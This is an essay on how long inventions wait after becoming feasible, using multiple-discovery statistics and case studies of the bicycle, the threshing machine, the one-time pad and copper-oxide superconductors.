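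Li and colleagues' own collection is a rather loose guide to whether discoveries were made independently. They treat papers as the same discovery when later papers cite each of them in place of the same earlier paper. By this standard, Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed the double helix of DNA independently of James Watson and Francis Crick, even though Watson and Crick had used Franklin's data.

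I think the assumption that h stays constant is a bigger problem.

A multiple shows that the rate of invention was high at the time, but the rate may have been close to zero for decades before. Merton himself gave two conditions, accumulated knowledge and the attention of enough investigators, and the attention can arrive long after the knowledge. A cluster of inventors, such as those who took up randomised trials in the 1920s, may have appeared because people's interests changed rather than because they could build something new.

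### Inventions that nobody made twice, or at all

Studies of ordinary discoveries, several of which Clancy reviews, have found far less duplication than Potter did. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. In structural biology, where teams deposit their protein models in a shared database before publication, 2.9 per cent of proteins had more than one team working on them independently. American patent officials decided only 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014, equal to about 0.02 per cent of the millions of successful applications filed in that period.

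Clancy converts these figures into waiting times in much the same way as above. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is 2 to 3 per cent a year, the chance that nobody does so in twenty years is 54 to 67 per cent. So if a typical paper or patent had not appeared, probably nobody would have replaced it within that time.

Potter and Clancy both sensibly attribute the large gap between 3 per cent and 38 per cent to the fact that important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that several teams had solved also earned more citations, 26 against 17 over five years. If an important idea has a 10 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it goes undiscovered for twenty years is only 12 per cent.

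Clancy worries about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people will have been looking for them. Potter replies that his list includes some of these, such as electrical induction, and that the share of multiples is high anyway. He calls this weak evidence because he did not separate such ideas from inventions that everybody wanted. Separating them would be worthwhile, and the two groups might roughly match the obvious and obscure halves of the earlier example.

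Political barriers provide a more direct test because they keep one side from hearing about the other's discoveries for years, which in effect makes w very long. The mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact with Soviet mathematicians became easier around 1990, he learned that they had done a great deal of work on such problems. This is one anecdote, and Clancy notes that the most important Soviet results may have reached the West anyway. Still, some ideas went unfound for decades among America's many able mathematicians.

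Potter's sample also has an unavoidable gap, because Wikipedia's timeline can only include inventions that somebody eventually made. An invention that was feasible in 1850 is missing if it was first made after 1970 or if nobody has thought of it yet. The sample is therefore most likely to leave out the inventions with the longest delays.

Simonton used the Poisson distribution to estimate what the lists leave out. The chance that exactly k people make a given discovery is e^(−μ)μ^k/k!, where μ is the average number of people who make each one. If μ is 1, 26 per cent of possible discoveries are made by two or more people, 37 per cent by exactly one, and 37 per cent by nobody. Simonton concluded that discoveries are improbable enough for a large proportion to be missed entirely. On this model, there can be many multiples and still more possible discoveries that nobody made.

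The exact proportion is not very reliable because it comes from extending a curve to cases nobody can observe, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that the curve has the wrong shape. But Merton had noticed the same difficulty without using a curve. He wrote that historians usually know who made a discovery but not how many others worked on the problem and failed.

### The bicycle

The other argument for short delays comes from taking an invention that seems late and looking for what was missing. Crawford (2019) did this for the bicycle. It needed no new science and looks like something a good medieval mechanic could have built, but its modern form did not appear until the 1880s.

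Crawford rejects two of the explanations that others have offered for the bicycle's late arrival. The first is that the roads were too bad. He replies that people can ride bicycles on dirt roads and pavements, and that the roads improved only after bicycles became common, partly because cyclists campaigned for it. The second is that horses already did the job. He answers that a bicycle cost less than a horse and needed no feed, and that inventors had been trying for centuries to replace the horse with human power. IEEE Spectrum, however, still lists the shortage of hard surfaces among the reasons early machines failed to catch on.

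Crawford finds the technical explanations more convincing, but only as reasons for the lack of a bicycle that people would buy in large numbers. An experimenter could have built a bicycle with a wooden frame, iron-rimmed wheels and a belt in place of a chain. Crawford went through the history to find out why nobody had.

For about four hundred years, inventors tried to build a carriage that its passengers could power themselves. Giovanni Fontana described one in the early 1400s, with four wheels and a loop of rope for the driver to pull. The French mathematician Jacques Ozanam published another design in 1696, in which one person steered while another worked treadles. Several inventors built such carriages in the eighteenth century, and one of the carriages covered the dozen miles from Paris to Versailles. These carriages were presumably too heavy to be practical.

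Karl von Drais, a forest official in Baden, also started with four wheels, in 1813. In 1817 he tried two, one behind the other, with a seat between them. The rider pushed off the ground with his feet and could reach twelve miles an hour. The *draisine* became a craze in 1818 and 1819, then faded, apparently because riders got hurt and pedestrians objected to sharing the pavement with them.

Pedals came into use by the 1860s, though some people date them to 1839. French makers attached them directly to the front wheel, so one turn of the pedals turned the wheel once. On a wheel 70 centimetres across, that moves the rider only 2.2 metres. On a modern bicycle, each turn of the pedals turns the wheel closer to three times, which gives about 6.6 metres. Going as far without gearing would take a wheel more than two metres across, which is too large for anyone's legs. Makers enlarged the front wheel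 as much as they could, which led to the penny-farthing of about 1870. It was fast but threw its rider over the front if it stopped suddenly.

A chain solves this problem by letting a small wheel turn faster than the pedals. John Starley produced the first commercially successful bicycle of this kind in 1885, and John Dunlop introduced inflatable tyres in 1888. Crawford thinks that making light, precise chains and gears at a reasonable price probably required nineteenth-century metalworking. Vulcanised rubber dates from 1839, and wire-spoked wheels replaced heavier ones during the same century.

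He also suggests that inflatable tyres were crucial, because riders put up with the dangerous high wheel partly for its smoother ride. But Starley's bicycle was selling three years before Dunlop's tyre, so the lack of inflatable tyres cannot have delayed the first successful bicycle, though the tyre may explain why bicycles became so popular.

The practical bicycle therefore came at most a few decades after its parts became available. The draisine, however, was made of wood and iron, and Crawford could not find a technical reason why nobody had built one centuries earlier. He doubts that people failed to realise a two-wheeler would balance, since they had already learned to balance in canoes and on horses. He falls back on the poverty of earlier societies and on Howes's explanation for the flying shuttle. Judging by this essay alone, the practical bicycle supports the view that inventions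 come soon after they become possible, but the draisine supports the opposite view.

### The threshing machine

Threshing, which means beating or rubbing grain out of its husk, is a clearer case of a missing part. There was an obvious reason to mechanise it, because the work was hard and every grain farmer had to do it. An English patent mentioned a threshing machine as early as 1636. According to The Roots of Progress' *Why did we wait so long for the threshing machine?*, Michael Menzies patented one in Scotland in 1734 that copied the motion of a hand-held flail. It soon broke at the speed it needed to run. A machine on trial in 1753 snapped off the ears of barley and wheat without getting the grain out, and another in the 1770s bruised the grain. Andrew Meikle built the first successful machine in 1786, using a rotating drum to rub the grain, as all later successful machines did.

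Farmers went on complaining about breakdowns for decades after Meikle, so better design was only part of the answer. Crawford hypothesizes that threshing takes both force and delicacy. Long before the Industrial Revolution, craftsmen could build flour mills, which need force, and looms, which need delicacy. But a machine that combined the two needed accurately made parts, preferably of iron. Inventors often sold only plans and left the building to village carpenters who, an American farm paper complained in 1831, "could hardly construct a button to a barn-door".

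A reader of the LessWrong copy of *Why did we wait so long for the threshing machine* proposed weak demand as a different explanation, because a loom earns money all year, while a thresher saves a few weeks of labour after the harvest and then stands idle. The thresher's price makes this more plausible. Collins, in *The Diffusion of the Threshing Machine in Britain, 1790-1880*, ranks it as the most expensive farm equipment of the nineteenth century after the steam plough. Weak demand could well have slowed the thresher's spread, but it doesn't explain why the early machines fell apart. People tried to build a thresher for at least fifty years before one worked, and there are records of how they failed. There are no comparable records of failed attempts at the flying shuttle or the draisine.

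### Who has to prove what

Crawford draws a rule from cases like these: anyone who calls an invention late must first check every part, material and process, not just whether the general idea was old. By one analysis that The Roots of Progress cites, James Watt's steam engine produced a quarter of a million times as much torque as the steam-spun ball that Hero of Alexandria described in the first century. The ball is therefore weak support for the claim, which people sometimes make, that the Romans could have had steam engines.

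Crawford broke this rule himself with the draisine. He had described it as made of materials known since antiquity, until Nick Szabo pointed out that it reportedly had brass bearings to reduce friction. Crawford now thinks he gave manufacturing too little weight. How much this matters depends on the type of bearing. In one post he calls them brass ball bearings, which would be a fairly new technology, but in The Roots of Progress' list of late inventions he calls them only brass bearings. If they were plain brass sleeves, a clockmaker in the 1600s could have made them, and the draisine was still a century or two late.

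Crawford's model for the opposite claim, that an invention could not have come before some particular ingredient, is the electronic computer. Armies and businesses badly wanted fast calculation, and engineers had already built several electromechanical machines, including the Harvard Mark I. ENIAC, completed in 1945 with more than 17,000 vacuum tubes, was about 600 times as fast as the Mark I at division and over 2,000 times as fast at multiplication. Because the tubes accounted for this speed, Crawford is confident that a practical computer was impossible before the vacuum tube amplifier was invented in 1907.

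This is good evidence for the earliest possible date, but it doesn't show that the computer came soon afterwards, since 38 years passed between 1907 and 1945. Crawford thinks early tubes may have been too unreliable, but he isn't sure, and he allows that engineers after 1907 might have lacked only a key insight. So the computer, his best example of an invention that had to wait for a missing part, could still have arrived several decades after it became possible.

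His rule also demands more evidence for a long delay than for a short one. An invention has an unlimited number of details, and nobody can rule out every one of them as an obstacle, so a determined sceptic can always say that the search wasn't thorough enough. The rule is a useful guard against careless claims, but it biases estimates of how common long delays are, because it counts every doubtful case as a short delay.

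### Making the claim testable

Always measuring an invention's delay from its newest component is more likely to mislead when there are more components. Suppose an invention has nine components that became available at random times over the previous 200 years. On average, the newest will be only 20 years older than the invention, whether or not it was ever the obstacle. With nineteen components, the average falls to ten years.

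Failed attempts at an invention are good evidence that a supposedly missing part was the obstacle, if that part would have fixed what went wrong. This evidence is fairly good for the threshing machine and very good for the computer. When nobody tried, as with the draisine before 1817, we can't tell from the history whether a missing part was the obstacle.

It is then sometimes possible to build the invention. In 1991 the Science Museum in London completed a calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed in the 1840s, built to the precision that engineers of his time could achieve, and it worked. This removed one long-standing explanation for the delay, that the parts could not have been made precisely enough. It does not show that Babbage could have afforded the machine or that anybody would have bought one, and the machine was a calculator, not a general-purpose computer. Bonneau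 and Miller did something similar on paper when they designed a version of Bitcoin without public-key signatures. A carpenter could test the draisine in a few weeks by making one with greased wooden axles and seeing how far it rolls.

If an invention was delayed by a missing part, other inventions that needed that part should have been delayed too. If poor workmanship held back the threshing machine, for example, it should also have held back other farm machines that combined force with delicacy. The mechanical reaper fits this prediction. Potter reports more than thirty attempts to build one in England and Scotland between 1786 and 1831, and the early models had serious reliability problems. However, Crawford already knew about the reaper when he formed his hypothesis, so it is weaker evidence than a machine he had not looked at would have been.

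The strictest test of this view is to name the missing part before anyone makes the invention, then see how soon the invention follows once the part arrives. The test also requires a definition of "soon". Crawford would not be surprised by a wait of two or three decades after a scientific discovery, and a great deal of other technology can improve in that time. The claim that inventions arrive once conditions are right can't be proved false unless it sets a limit, such as nine inventions in ten arriving within thirty years of their last ingredient.

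## The one-time pad on the telegraph, 1845 to 1949

The one-time pad would break a thirty-year limit if the idea was the only thing missing. It is a good test case because it has so few parts that historians can easily check every one, as Crawford demands. Two correspondents need paper, simple addition, a source of random numbers (such as slips drawn from a hat), and a safe way to exchange a list before they start. All of this was old by 1845, when a published codebook already recommended that telegraph users add secret numbers to their messages.

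### Codebooks and secret numbers

Telegraph companies charged by the word, and a twenty-word message across the Atlantic cost $100 in 1866, according to Bellovin's *Compression, Correction, Confidentiality, and Comprehension*. Businesses saved money with *codebooks*, which listed short codes for words and phrases. In one travellers' code of 1896, the word GULLIBLE meant that customs had seized the sender's baggage.

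A codebook gives little secrecy if anyone can buy a copy. Francis Smith, Samuel Morse's business partner, dealt with this in the first telegraph codebook, *The Secret Corresponding Vocabulary* of 1845. It assigned numbers to 55,372 words, by the count in the *annotated directory of scanned telegraphic codes*, starting again at each letter of the alphabet. "Ciphering" was C.1701, so two people who had agreed to add 9 would send C.1710. Smith also suggested agreeing on several numbers and using them in any order they liked.

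A single secret number gives poor protection. "Ciphering" becomes C.1710 every time, so common words soon stand out, and an eavesdropper who guesses one can subtract to find the secret number and read everything else. Rotating among five numbers only splits the message into five parts that can each be broken the same way. Smith nevertheless told readers that such variations would make attempts at deciphering "utterly hopeless". He would have been right if he had also told them to choose the numbers at random and never use one twice.

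### Miller's shift-numbers

Frank Miller, a banker in Sacramento, published both instructions in 1882. Historians overlooked them until 2011, when Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who collects codebooks, found them during a free afternoon at the Library of Congress. He had asked for Miller's book because its title mentioned secrecy (Markoff, 2011, *Early use of one time pad technique discovered*).

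Miller told a banker in the West to write a list of irregular "shift-numbers", such as 483, 281, 175 and 892, and send a copy to a banker in New York, who would send back a different list. Each man crossed out a number once he had used it. In his preface, quoted in *one time pad history rewritten* (Rijmenants, 2011), Miller told each banker to write his own list in black ink and the other man's in red on the facing page. This kept the two from using the same number at the same time.

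To encipher a word, the sender added the next shift-number to the word's serial number in the codebook. The highest serial number was 14,000, although Bellovin counts only 12,800 words, perhaps because some entries were blank. If the sum was more than 14,000, the sender subtracted 14,000. With a shift of 483, entry 13,800 gives 14,283, which becomes 283. Because 283 is smaller than 483, the receiver adds 14,000 before subtracting 483 to recover 13,800.

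If every shift from 1 to 14,000 is equally likely, an eavesdropper who sees 283 has no reason to favour any entry in the book over another, because for each entry exactly one shift would have turned it into 283. Collecting more telegrams doesn't help, because every word has its own shift.

The shifts in Miller's own examples fall short of this because they all have three digits. If the shifts run only from 0 to 999, at most 1,000 entries could have produced 283 (13,284 to 14,000 and 1 to 283). The eavesdropper can therefore rule out 93 per cent of the book. Because the entries are in alphabetical order, the word must come from near the beginning or end of the alphabet.

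For a banker this could be disastrous. Suppose "buy" is entry 1,900 and "sell" is entry 11,100. With three-digit shifts, "buy" always goes out as a number between 1,900 and 2,899 and "sell" as one between 11,100 and 12,099, so anyone with the book can tell them apart. Rijmenants thinks users would have been tempted to choose small shifts anyway, to avoid the awkward subtraction.

It is therefore unclear how well Miller understood his invention. The historian David Kahn told Markoff that Miller probably invented the one-time pad "without knowing why it was perfectly secure or even that it was". Bellovin, in *Frank Miller*, credits him with more understanding. Miller emphasised that the differences between shift-numbers must not be regular, and he warned that a system was open to detection if a cipher word could have the same meaning twice. But he didn't say how to produce irregular numbers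 or that they should go up to 14,000.

### Vernam's tape machine

Bellovin doubts that anyone ever used Miller's system for real messages. The idea next appeared at the telephone company AT&T in 1917, when the engineer Gilbert Vernam was looking for a way to encrypt teleprinter messages. A teleprinter represents each character by five positions on a paper tape, each either punched or blank. Vernam's machine read a message tape and a key tape together. It sent a hole wherever the two differed and a blank wherever they matched.

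If 1 stands for a hole, the letter A is 11000. With a key character of 10011, the machine sends 01011. The receiving machine combines 01011 with its own copy of the key character and recovers 11000. The arithmetic is like Miller's, except that the numbers wrap round at 2 instead of 14,000.

Kahn had credited Vernam with making the key random and Joseph Mauborgne, an officer in the US Army Signal Corps, with the rule against repeating it. After searching the surviving files, Bellovin concluded in *Vernam, Mauborgne, and Friedman* that the reverse was probably closer to the truth. Two American codebreakers, William Friedman and Herbert Yardley, had each just found out how to break ciphers that used a passage from a book as a long key. Mauborgne knew this, and Vernam could hardly have heard it from anyone else. Bellovin thinks Mauborgne probably told Vernam to use random keys, but he calls the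 point debatable.

Neither man fully understood what they had. Single-use key tapes were a nuisance to make and deliver, so Vernam's colleague Lyman Morehouse proposed combining two loops of tape, one with 1,000 characters and the other with 999. The combined key doesn't repeat for 999,000 characters, and each loop is only about 2.5 metres long. Bellovin puts a day's traffic at 100,000 characters or more, which would take at least 250 metres of fresh random tape at the same spacing.

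In August 1918 the army's intelligence branch judged the two-loop key to be "absolutely indecipherable". On 28 November 1919 Mauborgne wrote that there would never be a real solution. Ten days later, Friedman's employer telegraphed to say that Friedman had found one. Friedman had looked for messages that used the same stretch of a loop, lined them up and tried likely words. This worked because the 999,000 characters of key had come from only 1,999 random ones, which left patterns in the key.

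Friedman also seems to have been the first to see why a single random tape is safe, probably in 1920. Codebreakers check a guess by seeing whether the key it implies makes sense of another part of the traffic. If every part has its own random key, they have nothing to check the guess against.

### The first regular users

Vernam received his patent on 22 July 1919, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2023). AT&T had little success selling his system to businesses in the 1920s, according to Cipher Machines and Cryptology, and the US army did not use single-use tapes widely until the Second World War.

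Diplomats adopted the method sooner. In the early 1920s Werner Kunze, Rudolf Schauffler and Erich Langlotz were working on French diplomatic codes for Germany. As codebreakers, they saw at once how much harder a one-time key would make their job. The German Foreign Office began to encipher its codebook numbers with paper pads, and in 1925 it bought the first machine for printing the pads.

Tiltman's *The GEE System-I* describes the pads that codebreakers encountered during the Second World War. Each sheet held 48 groups of five digits. A clerk added one group to each code number, digit by digit and without carrying, so that 13024 and 02983 made 15907. This was easier than Miller's method, in which sums wrapped around at 14,000. The clerk sent the sheet's number with the message so that the receiver knew where to start.

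Even so, American codebreakers solved the system during the war, because the machine's digits were predictable. The Germans had used these pads for over ten years and apparently never suspected a weakness. Soviet pads failed because the centre that produced them duplicated thousands of pages in early 1942 and bound the copies into different pads, which let the Americans and British read part of the Soviet traffic. Both failures came from the difficulty of supplying enough random key.

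### Shannon's proof

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, proved that the one-time pad is unbreakable. He wrote up the proof in a confidential report by 1946 and published it in 1949.

Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, assumed that the enemy knows everything about the system except the key. The enemy also has some idea of how likely each message is before intercepting anything. Shannon defined *perfect secrecy* to mean that seeing the ciphertext doesn't change any of these probabilities. If M is a message and E is the enciphered version, the condition for every M and E is

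P(M | E) = P(M).

The left side is the probability of the message after the enemy has seen the ciphertext, and the right side is its probability before. Bayes' theorem gives

P(M | E) = P(M) × P(E | M) / P(E),

so the condition holds if P(E | M) = P(E). In other words, every message must be equally likely to produce a given ciphertext.

Suppose an eavesdropper thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a banker will send "buy" and a 30 per cent chance of "sell". If Miller's shifts are equally likely to be any number from 1 to 14,000, each word has a 1 in 14,000 chance of becoming 283, so seeing 283 gives the eavesdropper no reason to change those estimates. Shannon's example of a perfect system used the same arithmetic as Miller's, with n in place of 14,000.

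Perfect secrecy also requires at least as many keys as possible messages. For any given ciphertext, each possible message must have a key that encrypts it to that ciphertext, or the enemy could rule that message out. These keys must all be different, because if two messages shared one, the receiver couldn't tell which message the sender meant. Three-digit shifts offer only 1,000 keys for 14,000 entries, so they can't provide perfect secrecy.

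This is why the key has to be at least as long as the message. On a teleprinter there are 32^n possible messages of n characters and 32^k possible keys of k characters, so there are enough keys only if k is at least n. Morehouse's two loops therefore could not give perfect secrecy for more than 1,999 characters, however long the combined key ran before it repeated.

The rule applies to the message after the sender has removed whatever is predictable in it. If a codebook replaces a whole sentence with one number, the key for that sentence needs only one number too. Telegraph codes suited the one-time pad well because they reduced both the cost of a telegram and the quantity of random numbers needed to encrypt it.

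### How late was it?

The one-time pad had several delays, and they measure different things:

| Step | Date | Years after Smith's codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Miller publishes the idea | 1882 | 37 |
| Vernam and Mauborgne reinvent it | 1917–18 | 72–73 |
| German diplomats use it regularly | about 1925 | about 80 |
| Shannon publishes the proof | 1949 | 104 |

The invention of the pad was delayed by at least 37 years, from 1845 to Miller in 1882. The delay was arguably longer, because ambassadors could have used random numbers to encrypt letters carried by courier long before the telegraph. After 1882 the idea was already in print, but people were slow to notice and adopt it.

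Until 2011, historians would have put the delay at about 72 years, because they did not know about Miller. Bellovin (2011), in *Doing History*, wrote that tracing Miller would have been impossible ten years earlier, before libraries had digitised so many old books and newspapers. Other inventions with a long apparent delay may also have an unknown first inventor, which would make their true delays shorter.

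Vernam and Mauborgne probably had the idea independently of Miller. Parker Hitt, Mauborgne's friend and colleague, attended the same military ball in San Francisco as Miller in 1907, and by 1914 he had argued that a key should be about as long as the message. Bellovin thinks Hitt and Miller almost certainly spoke at the ball, but he judges it "not proven" that Miller passed on the idea. Mauborgne told Kahn that he had thought of it himself while working with Vernam.

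The proof was also late. Shannon's argument for perfect secrecy needs only some counting and Bayes' theorem, which dates from 1763. His new contribution was to define secrecy in terms of what the enemy believes before and after seeing the encrypted message. But the late proof can't explain the pad's late adoption, since the Germans adopted it more than twenty years before Shannon published.

### Why so few people wanted it

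Vernam (1926), in *Cipher Printing Telegraph Systems*, called a random, never-repeated key "absolutely unbreakable" but thought it too slow and error-prone for general use without machines. The number of key lists also grows quickly with the number of users. If twenty banks all write to one another and each pair needs two lists, they need 380 in total.

This is a good reason for armies and large businesses not to have used the one-time pad, but a much weaker one for two bankers or a foreign ministry writing to one embassy. A clerk could have made Miller's shifts by drawing the thousands from fourteen slips of paper in one hat and the other three digits from ten slips in another. At two numbers a minute, he could make a list of 1,000 in a little over eight hours, enough for a hundred ten-word telegrams. The Germans did far more work than this for their diplomatic messages.

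Miller's scheme also had no convenient way to keep the sender and receiver at the same place in their lists. He assumed that telegrams would arrive in the order they were written, but an urgent telegram could overtake a cheap overnight one. The receiver would then subtract the wrong numbers and get nonsense. The sender could use a codeword, PECCADILLO, to tell the receiver where to start, but Bellovin considers it clumsy. The Germans' numbered sheets solved the problem. A bank that used Miller's system would probably have come up with something similar within weeks, so the flaw is better evidence that nobody used the system than an explanation of why.

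A simpler explanation is that hardly anybody read the book. It was poor at shortening telegrams, since most of its codewords stood for a single word. A codebook is also more useful when more correspondents own it, and Miller had a full-time job and little time to promote his. Robert Slater's secrecy code was even worse at shortening messages but went through nine editions, the last in 1938. Slater was secretary of a telegraph company, and Bellovin suspects that marketing explains why his code did better than Miller's. Slater's success also suggests there was a market for secrecy.

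Yet Miller had some readers. According to Bellovin's slides for a talk on *Frank Miller*, there are signs of a second printing, and one known owner of the book chose a different code with much weaker secrecy despite having Miller's almost unbreakable cipher to hand.

The most convincing explanation is that people didn't know how weak their ciphers were. In 1899, seventeen years after Miller's book, the US War Department published a code that suggested adding a series of key numbers such as 25, 50, 75 and 100, but then advised against using 50 or 100. Friedman later conjectured that European codebreakers had little trouble reading the State Department's messages in this period.

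People can't tell from using a cipher whether it has been broken. A weaver can see that a faster loom makes more cloth, but a banker may never find out that a rival is reading his telegrams. So even people who cared about secrecy had little reason to pay for more of it. This explanation also fits the people who did adopt the pad, since Kunze and his colleagues broke codes for a living, and Mauborgne had just learned that his own army's long keys were unsafe.

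Another cipher was also neglected, which suggests that the neglect of Miller's was not unusual. Thomas Jefferson invented a cipher made of lettered wheels in the 1790s, but it was soon forgotten. The French codebreaker Étienne Bazeries reinvented it, and Hitt and Mauborgne improved it for the US Army. Historians did not find Jefferson's version among his papers until 1922.

The one-time pad is therefore strong evidence that good ideas can go unused for decades. Nobody has identified a missing part that arrived between 1845 and 1882, and Miller's book shows that someone with no known training in ciphers could think of the method. The evidence is stronger than for the flying shuttle because Smith's codebook shows how close people already were to it.

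But what happened after 1917 gives some support to the opposing view. Only one person is known to have had the idea in the 72 years before Vernam, a rate of about 1.4 per cent a year. Then the war put engineers and codebreakers to work on the same problem, and within about eight years one group had reinvented the pad and another had put it into regular use. The rate rose because more capable people were paying attention, even though the pencil-and-paper version needed nothing new. A forecaster in 1900 could not have predicted this from the ingredients alone, and could have learned more by counting the people who knew how to break a cipher.

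## Superconductors that were made but not tested

A superconductor is much easier to recognise than a weak cipher, because anyone who cools it far enough can measure its electrical resistance falling to zero. Yet chemists made at least two record-breaking superconductors years before anyone tested them this way.

### How to recognise a superconductor

Cooling lowers an ordinary metal's resistance but never eliminates it, while a superconductor's resistance vanishes at its *critical temperature*. Below that temperature, the superconductor also pushes out magnetic fields (the Meissner effect).

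To find the critical temperature, an experimenter attaches four contacts to a sample, passes a current I through the outer two and measures the voltage V between the inner two. The resistance, V/I, excludes that of the contacts. The experimenter then cools the sample and watches for a sudden drop in resistance. Other changes inside a material can also lower its resistance, so careful groups also run a magnetic test for the Meissner effect. This test needs no contacts and works on loose powder.

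Whether a test detects superconductivity depends on how cold the sample gets. Liquid nitrogen boils at 77 K and costs less than half as much as milk, according to Physics World's *Resistance is futile*. Liquid hydrogen boils at about 20 K and liquid helium at 4.2 K, but helium is far more expensive and harder to handle. A material with a critical temperature of 36 K does not superconduct in liquid nitrogen, so an experimenter who stops at 77 K will miss its superconductivity.

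### Sixty-two years to reach 23 K

Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in mercury in 1911. These are some of the later records:

| Material | Critical temperature | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 4.15 K | 1911 |
| Vanadium–silicon (V₃Si) | about 17 K | 1953 |
| Niobium–tin (Nb₃Sn) | 18 K | 1954 |
| Niobium–germanium (Nb₃Ge) | 23.3 K | 1973 |
| Lanthanum–barium–copper oxide | 35 K | 1986 |
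| Yttrium–barium–copper oxide | 93 K | 1987 |

Vigman (1987), in *High-temperature superconductivity in metal-oxide ceramics*, contrasted the climb from 18 K to 23 K, which took almost twenty years, with the rise of about 15 K a month that followed the discovery of 1986. (Whether that counts as a discontinuity is a separate question.)

Physicists had a theory to guide them for part of the slow period. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained how electrons, which normally repel one another, can form pairs. A moving electron pulls the positive ions of the crystal slightly towards it, and the extra positive charge left in its wake attracts a second electron. Canfield and Crabtree (2003), in *Magnesium Diboride*, give the theory's formula for the critical temperature T_c, which in slightly simpler notation is

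k T_c = 1.13 ħω exp(−1/(NV)).

Here ħω is a typical energy of the crystal's vibrations, N measures how many electrons are available to pair, V is the strength of the attraction between them, and k converts temperature into energy. If the vibrations have an energy equivalent to 300 K, the critical temperature is about 12 K when NV is 0.3 and about 28 K when NV is 0.4. A modest error in estimating V can therefore change the predicted critical temperature from an ordinary one to a record.

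Researchers could raise ħω by choosing light elements, and N by choosing transition metals such as niobium and vanadium. They had no good way to predict or control V, so they mostly concentrated on the other two. This worked until 1973, when the record transition temperature stuck at 23 K and many moved on to other problems.

### The copper oxides that nobody cooled enough

In 1973, chemists found that lanthanum copper oxide, La₂CuO₄, can conduct like a metal, according to Golovashkin's *High-temperature superconducting ceramics (review of experimental results)* (1987). Chemists also added strontium to it that year. In 1979, a group at the Kurnakov Institute in Moscow made versions with barium, strontium and calcium, and found that their resistance changed with temperature as a metal's does.

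One of the Moscow samples had the formula La₁.₈Sr₀.₂CuO₄. Researchers at Bell Labs made an oxide of the same composition early in 1987 and found that it superconducts at about 37 K. The physicist Vitaly Ginzburg said in his 2003 Nobel lecture that the Moscow chemists had taken no measurements below the temperature of liquid nitrogen (77 K), which is about 40 degrees above that transition.

Ginzburg didn't say why they stopped there. Liquid nitrogen was cheap, and 77 K is cold enough to show that a material conducts like a metal, which is what they reported. They would have needed a reason to pay for helium, and few people hoped to find a superconductor in a copper oxide.

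Claude Michel, Larbi Er-Rakho and Bernard Raveau in Caen also studied copper oxides, because they were interested in oxygen-poor compounds as high-temperature catalysts. In *Perovskite-Type Oxides*, Bednorz and Müller (1987) report that the French group measured the conductivity of a barium–lanthanum–copper oxide from 300 °C down to −100 °C (173 K). Paul Chu, a superconductivity researcher in Houston, told Garisto (2023) that Raveau's group had cooled the material to 77 K. Bednorz had worked from the French paper, so his figure is probably right for that experiment, and Chu may have been thinking of another.

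Bednorz and Müller later found that the compound in the paper does not superconduct at any temperature they tried, so colder measurements on it would not have revealed superconductivity. But Raveau's laboratory had also studied layered strontium versions by 1981, and some of those compositions do superconduct.

The delay for these materials was therefore at least seven years, from the Moscow samples of 1979 to the discovery in January 1986. It was thirteen years if the strontium compound of 1973 contained a suitable amount of strontium. Even the compound without strontium might have been superconducting. Golovashkin cites a test that found no superconductivity in it down to 4.2 K, but Physics Today's *Even lanthanum copper oxide is superconducting* (1987) reports that other groups found superconductivity in some samples at up to 40 K, apparently depending on their exact lanthanum and oxygen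 content. Golovashkin thought the discovery could have come ten years earlier and blamed "some psychological barrier".

Ginzburg's group at the Lebedev Institute, also in Moscow, had been looking for ways to make high-temperature superconductors since the 1960s. In 1976 they wrote that layered compounds were among the most promising candidates, although they had not proposed copper oxides and, as far as Ginzburg knew, nobody else had either. Three years later, chemists in the same city made a layered compound that superconducts at 36 K, but nobody noticed its superconductivity. This is a clearer case of divided knowledge than the maser, since a conversation between the two groups and a test in liquid helium could have been enough to discover it.

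### From Zurich to a pottery kiln

Alex Müller and Georg Bednorz, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, began looking for superconducting oxides in 1983. They had noticed that a few oxides superconducted at surprisingly high temperatures for materials with so few mobile electrons. Two of these, found in the mid-1970s, reached about 13 K. This combination suggested a large V, the part of the formula that other searchers tended to neglect.

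They planned to look for ions that distort the cage of oxygen atoms around them, because an electron moving among such ions should interact strongly with the crystal. Nickel, iron and copper can all form suitable ions. The two researchers tried nickel first and found nothing in two years. For much of that time Bednorz had to measure samples in the late evening on another group's equipment, and by 1985 they wondered whether the material they were looking for existed.

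Late that year Bednorz came across the French paper. He made a series of barium–lanthanum–copper oxides within a day, but a visit from IBM's director of research and then a long holiday delayed the measurements until mid-January 1986. The resistance of one sample fell by half at 11 K. Within two weeks he and Müller had raised the temperature at which the drop began to 35 K by changing the composition and heat treatment.

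They were lucky that their method of mixing the ingredients in solution did not reproduce the French compound cleanly, because the unintended layered material in the mixture turned out to be the superconductor. But they were able to detect it because they were cooling every sample far enough for superconductivity to appear.

Few people took notice at first. Physicists had seen many reports of high-temperature superconductors that nobody could reproduce. Bednorz and Müller also could not check for the Meissner effect until a new instrument was ready in September. According to Garisto, their paper received no citations in 1986 and more than a thousand in 1987. Shoji Tanaka's group in Tokyo confirmed the result in late November.

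Chu then found that squeezing the material to about 10,000 atmospheres raised its critical temperature to around 50 K. He tried to get the same effect chemically by replacing lanthanum with yttrium, whose ions are smaller. On 29 January 1987, his colleagues in Huntsville, Alabama, made a yttrium–barium–copper oxide that superconducted above 90 K, so it could be cooled with liquid nitrogen.

The physicist Paul Grant and his daughter Heidi published a recipe that anyone with a pottery kiln could follow. The maker mixes 1.13 grams of yttrium oxide, 3.95 grams of barium carbonate and 2.39 grams of copper oxide, which gives one yttrium atom for every two of barium and three of copper. The maker then bakes the powder at 950 °C, grinds it again, presses it, bakes it a second time in oxygen and lets it cool slowly.

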